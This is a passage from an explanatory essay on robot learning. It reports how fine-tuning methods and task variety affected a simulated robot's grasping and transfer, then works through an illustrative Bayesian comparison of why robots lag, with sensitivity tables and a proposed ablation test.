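- In the third, the policy learned to produce movements that the value function scored highly.

The choice of learning method made a large difference. All three methods started from the same policy and had the same number of attempts. With many training tasks, the third method beat simple imitation by 43 to 50 percentage points on those tasks, and the second beat it by 15 to 21.

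But the variety of practice also mattered. When the policy practiced on only one task, it got worse at picking up other objects. With more tasks, the two methods that used a value function began to improve performance in unfamiliar rooms, by up to 58 points, and with unfamiliar objects, by up to 39 points. Practicing with more kinds of object helped more broadly than practicing with one object in more rooms.

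The gains also depended on how similar the tasks were. Practice with spatulas probably helped the robot pick up knives and forks, which need a similar grasp. The third method made it worse at picking up wine bottles, even after 144 tasks. On a second, more varied set of simulated tasks, Korniak and colleagues found forgetting but no transfer to new tasks. Even a good learning method seems to need experience fairly close to the new task.

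The experiment ran entirely in simulation, and its main tests involved only picking things up. The simulated robot made 28,800 attempts across 144 tasks, which would take one real robot 60 days of nonstop work at three minutes per attempt.

### A worked update

Bayes' rule can show how much all this should change someone's mind. Suppose exactly one of three things is the main reason robots lag:

- $K$: robots have absorbed too little relevant knowledge.
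- $A$: their learning algorithms get too little out of the data they have.
- $O$: other constraints, such as hardware, safety, slow testing or money, hold them back.

In reality the causes overlap, and different tasks may have different main limits, but treating them as exclusive makes the arithmetic possible.

Let $E_1$ be the fact that robots improved quickly as their data grew, and $E_2$ the fact that some can now attempt new tasks with almost no data for those tasks. The odds form of the rule, used earlier for one piece of evidence, now multiplies each hypothesis's starting odds by two likelihoods. The likelihood of $E_2$ must be conditional on $E_1$, because both facts come partly from the same models and would otherwise be counted twice.

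The following numbers are invented for illustration. The three hypotheses start out equally likely.

| | $K$ | $A$ | $O$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Likelihood of $E_1$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood of $E_2$, given $E_1$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Probability afterward | 58% | 29% | 13% |

If knowledge is the main limit, we would expect fast progress when data grows. Fast progress is less surprising under $A$ than it might seem, because learning methods were also improving. It is least likely under $O$, since grippers changed little, though more money could have produced some progress anyway.

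The likelihoods for $E_2$ are closer together. Under $K$, a policy with broad experience should need little data for a task that resembles one it has already learned. Under $A$, a better learner should also need little data, but Generalist says it added nothing specifically to make GEN-1.5 learn from one demonstration. If other constraints were the main limit, we would have less reason to expect this ability to appear now.

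The products add up to 0.69, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities. $E_1$ alone would raise $K$ from 33% to 50%, and $E_2$ adds another eight percentage points. The next table shows how the result changes when one judgment is changed at a time.

| Changed judgment | $K$ | $A$ | $O$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| $E_1$ is equally likely under all three, because everything grew at once | 42% | 33% | 25% |
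| The new tasks closely resembled the training data, so the likelihoods of $E_2$ are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 | 70% | 19% | 11% |
| The new tasks were truly new, so the likelihoods of $E_2$ are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 | 32% | 50% | 18% |
| $A$ starts out three times as likely as each of the others | 37% | 55% | 8% |
| $O$ starts out three times as likely as each of the others | 46% | 23% | 31% |

If we give the trend no weight, the probability of $K$ falls by 16 percentage points, but $K$ is still the most probable explanation. $A$ becomes the most probable if we decide that the tasks were truly new, or if we start with a strong belief in $A$. If $K$ and $A$ start out equally probable and we keep these likelihoods for $E_1$, they end up equally probable when $E_2$ is 1.6 times as likely under $A$ as under $K$.

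The remixing objection therefore supports the view that knowledge is what the robots lack, even though it makes them look less clever. People most impressed by GEN-1.5's dustpan should move toward $A$, because they think the robot did something that wasn't in its data.

A developer could test this directly by removing every recording of someone twisting off a lid from the pretraining data, retraining the model, and giving it one demonstration with a jar. If the model could no longer open the jar, its earlier success had depended on stored knowledge of lids. If it did almost as well as before, it had learned the skill from a few seconds of demonstration and from experience with other things. Retraining a full-sized model would be expensive, but a smaller one might be enough if it could already learn from one demonstration.
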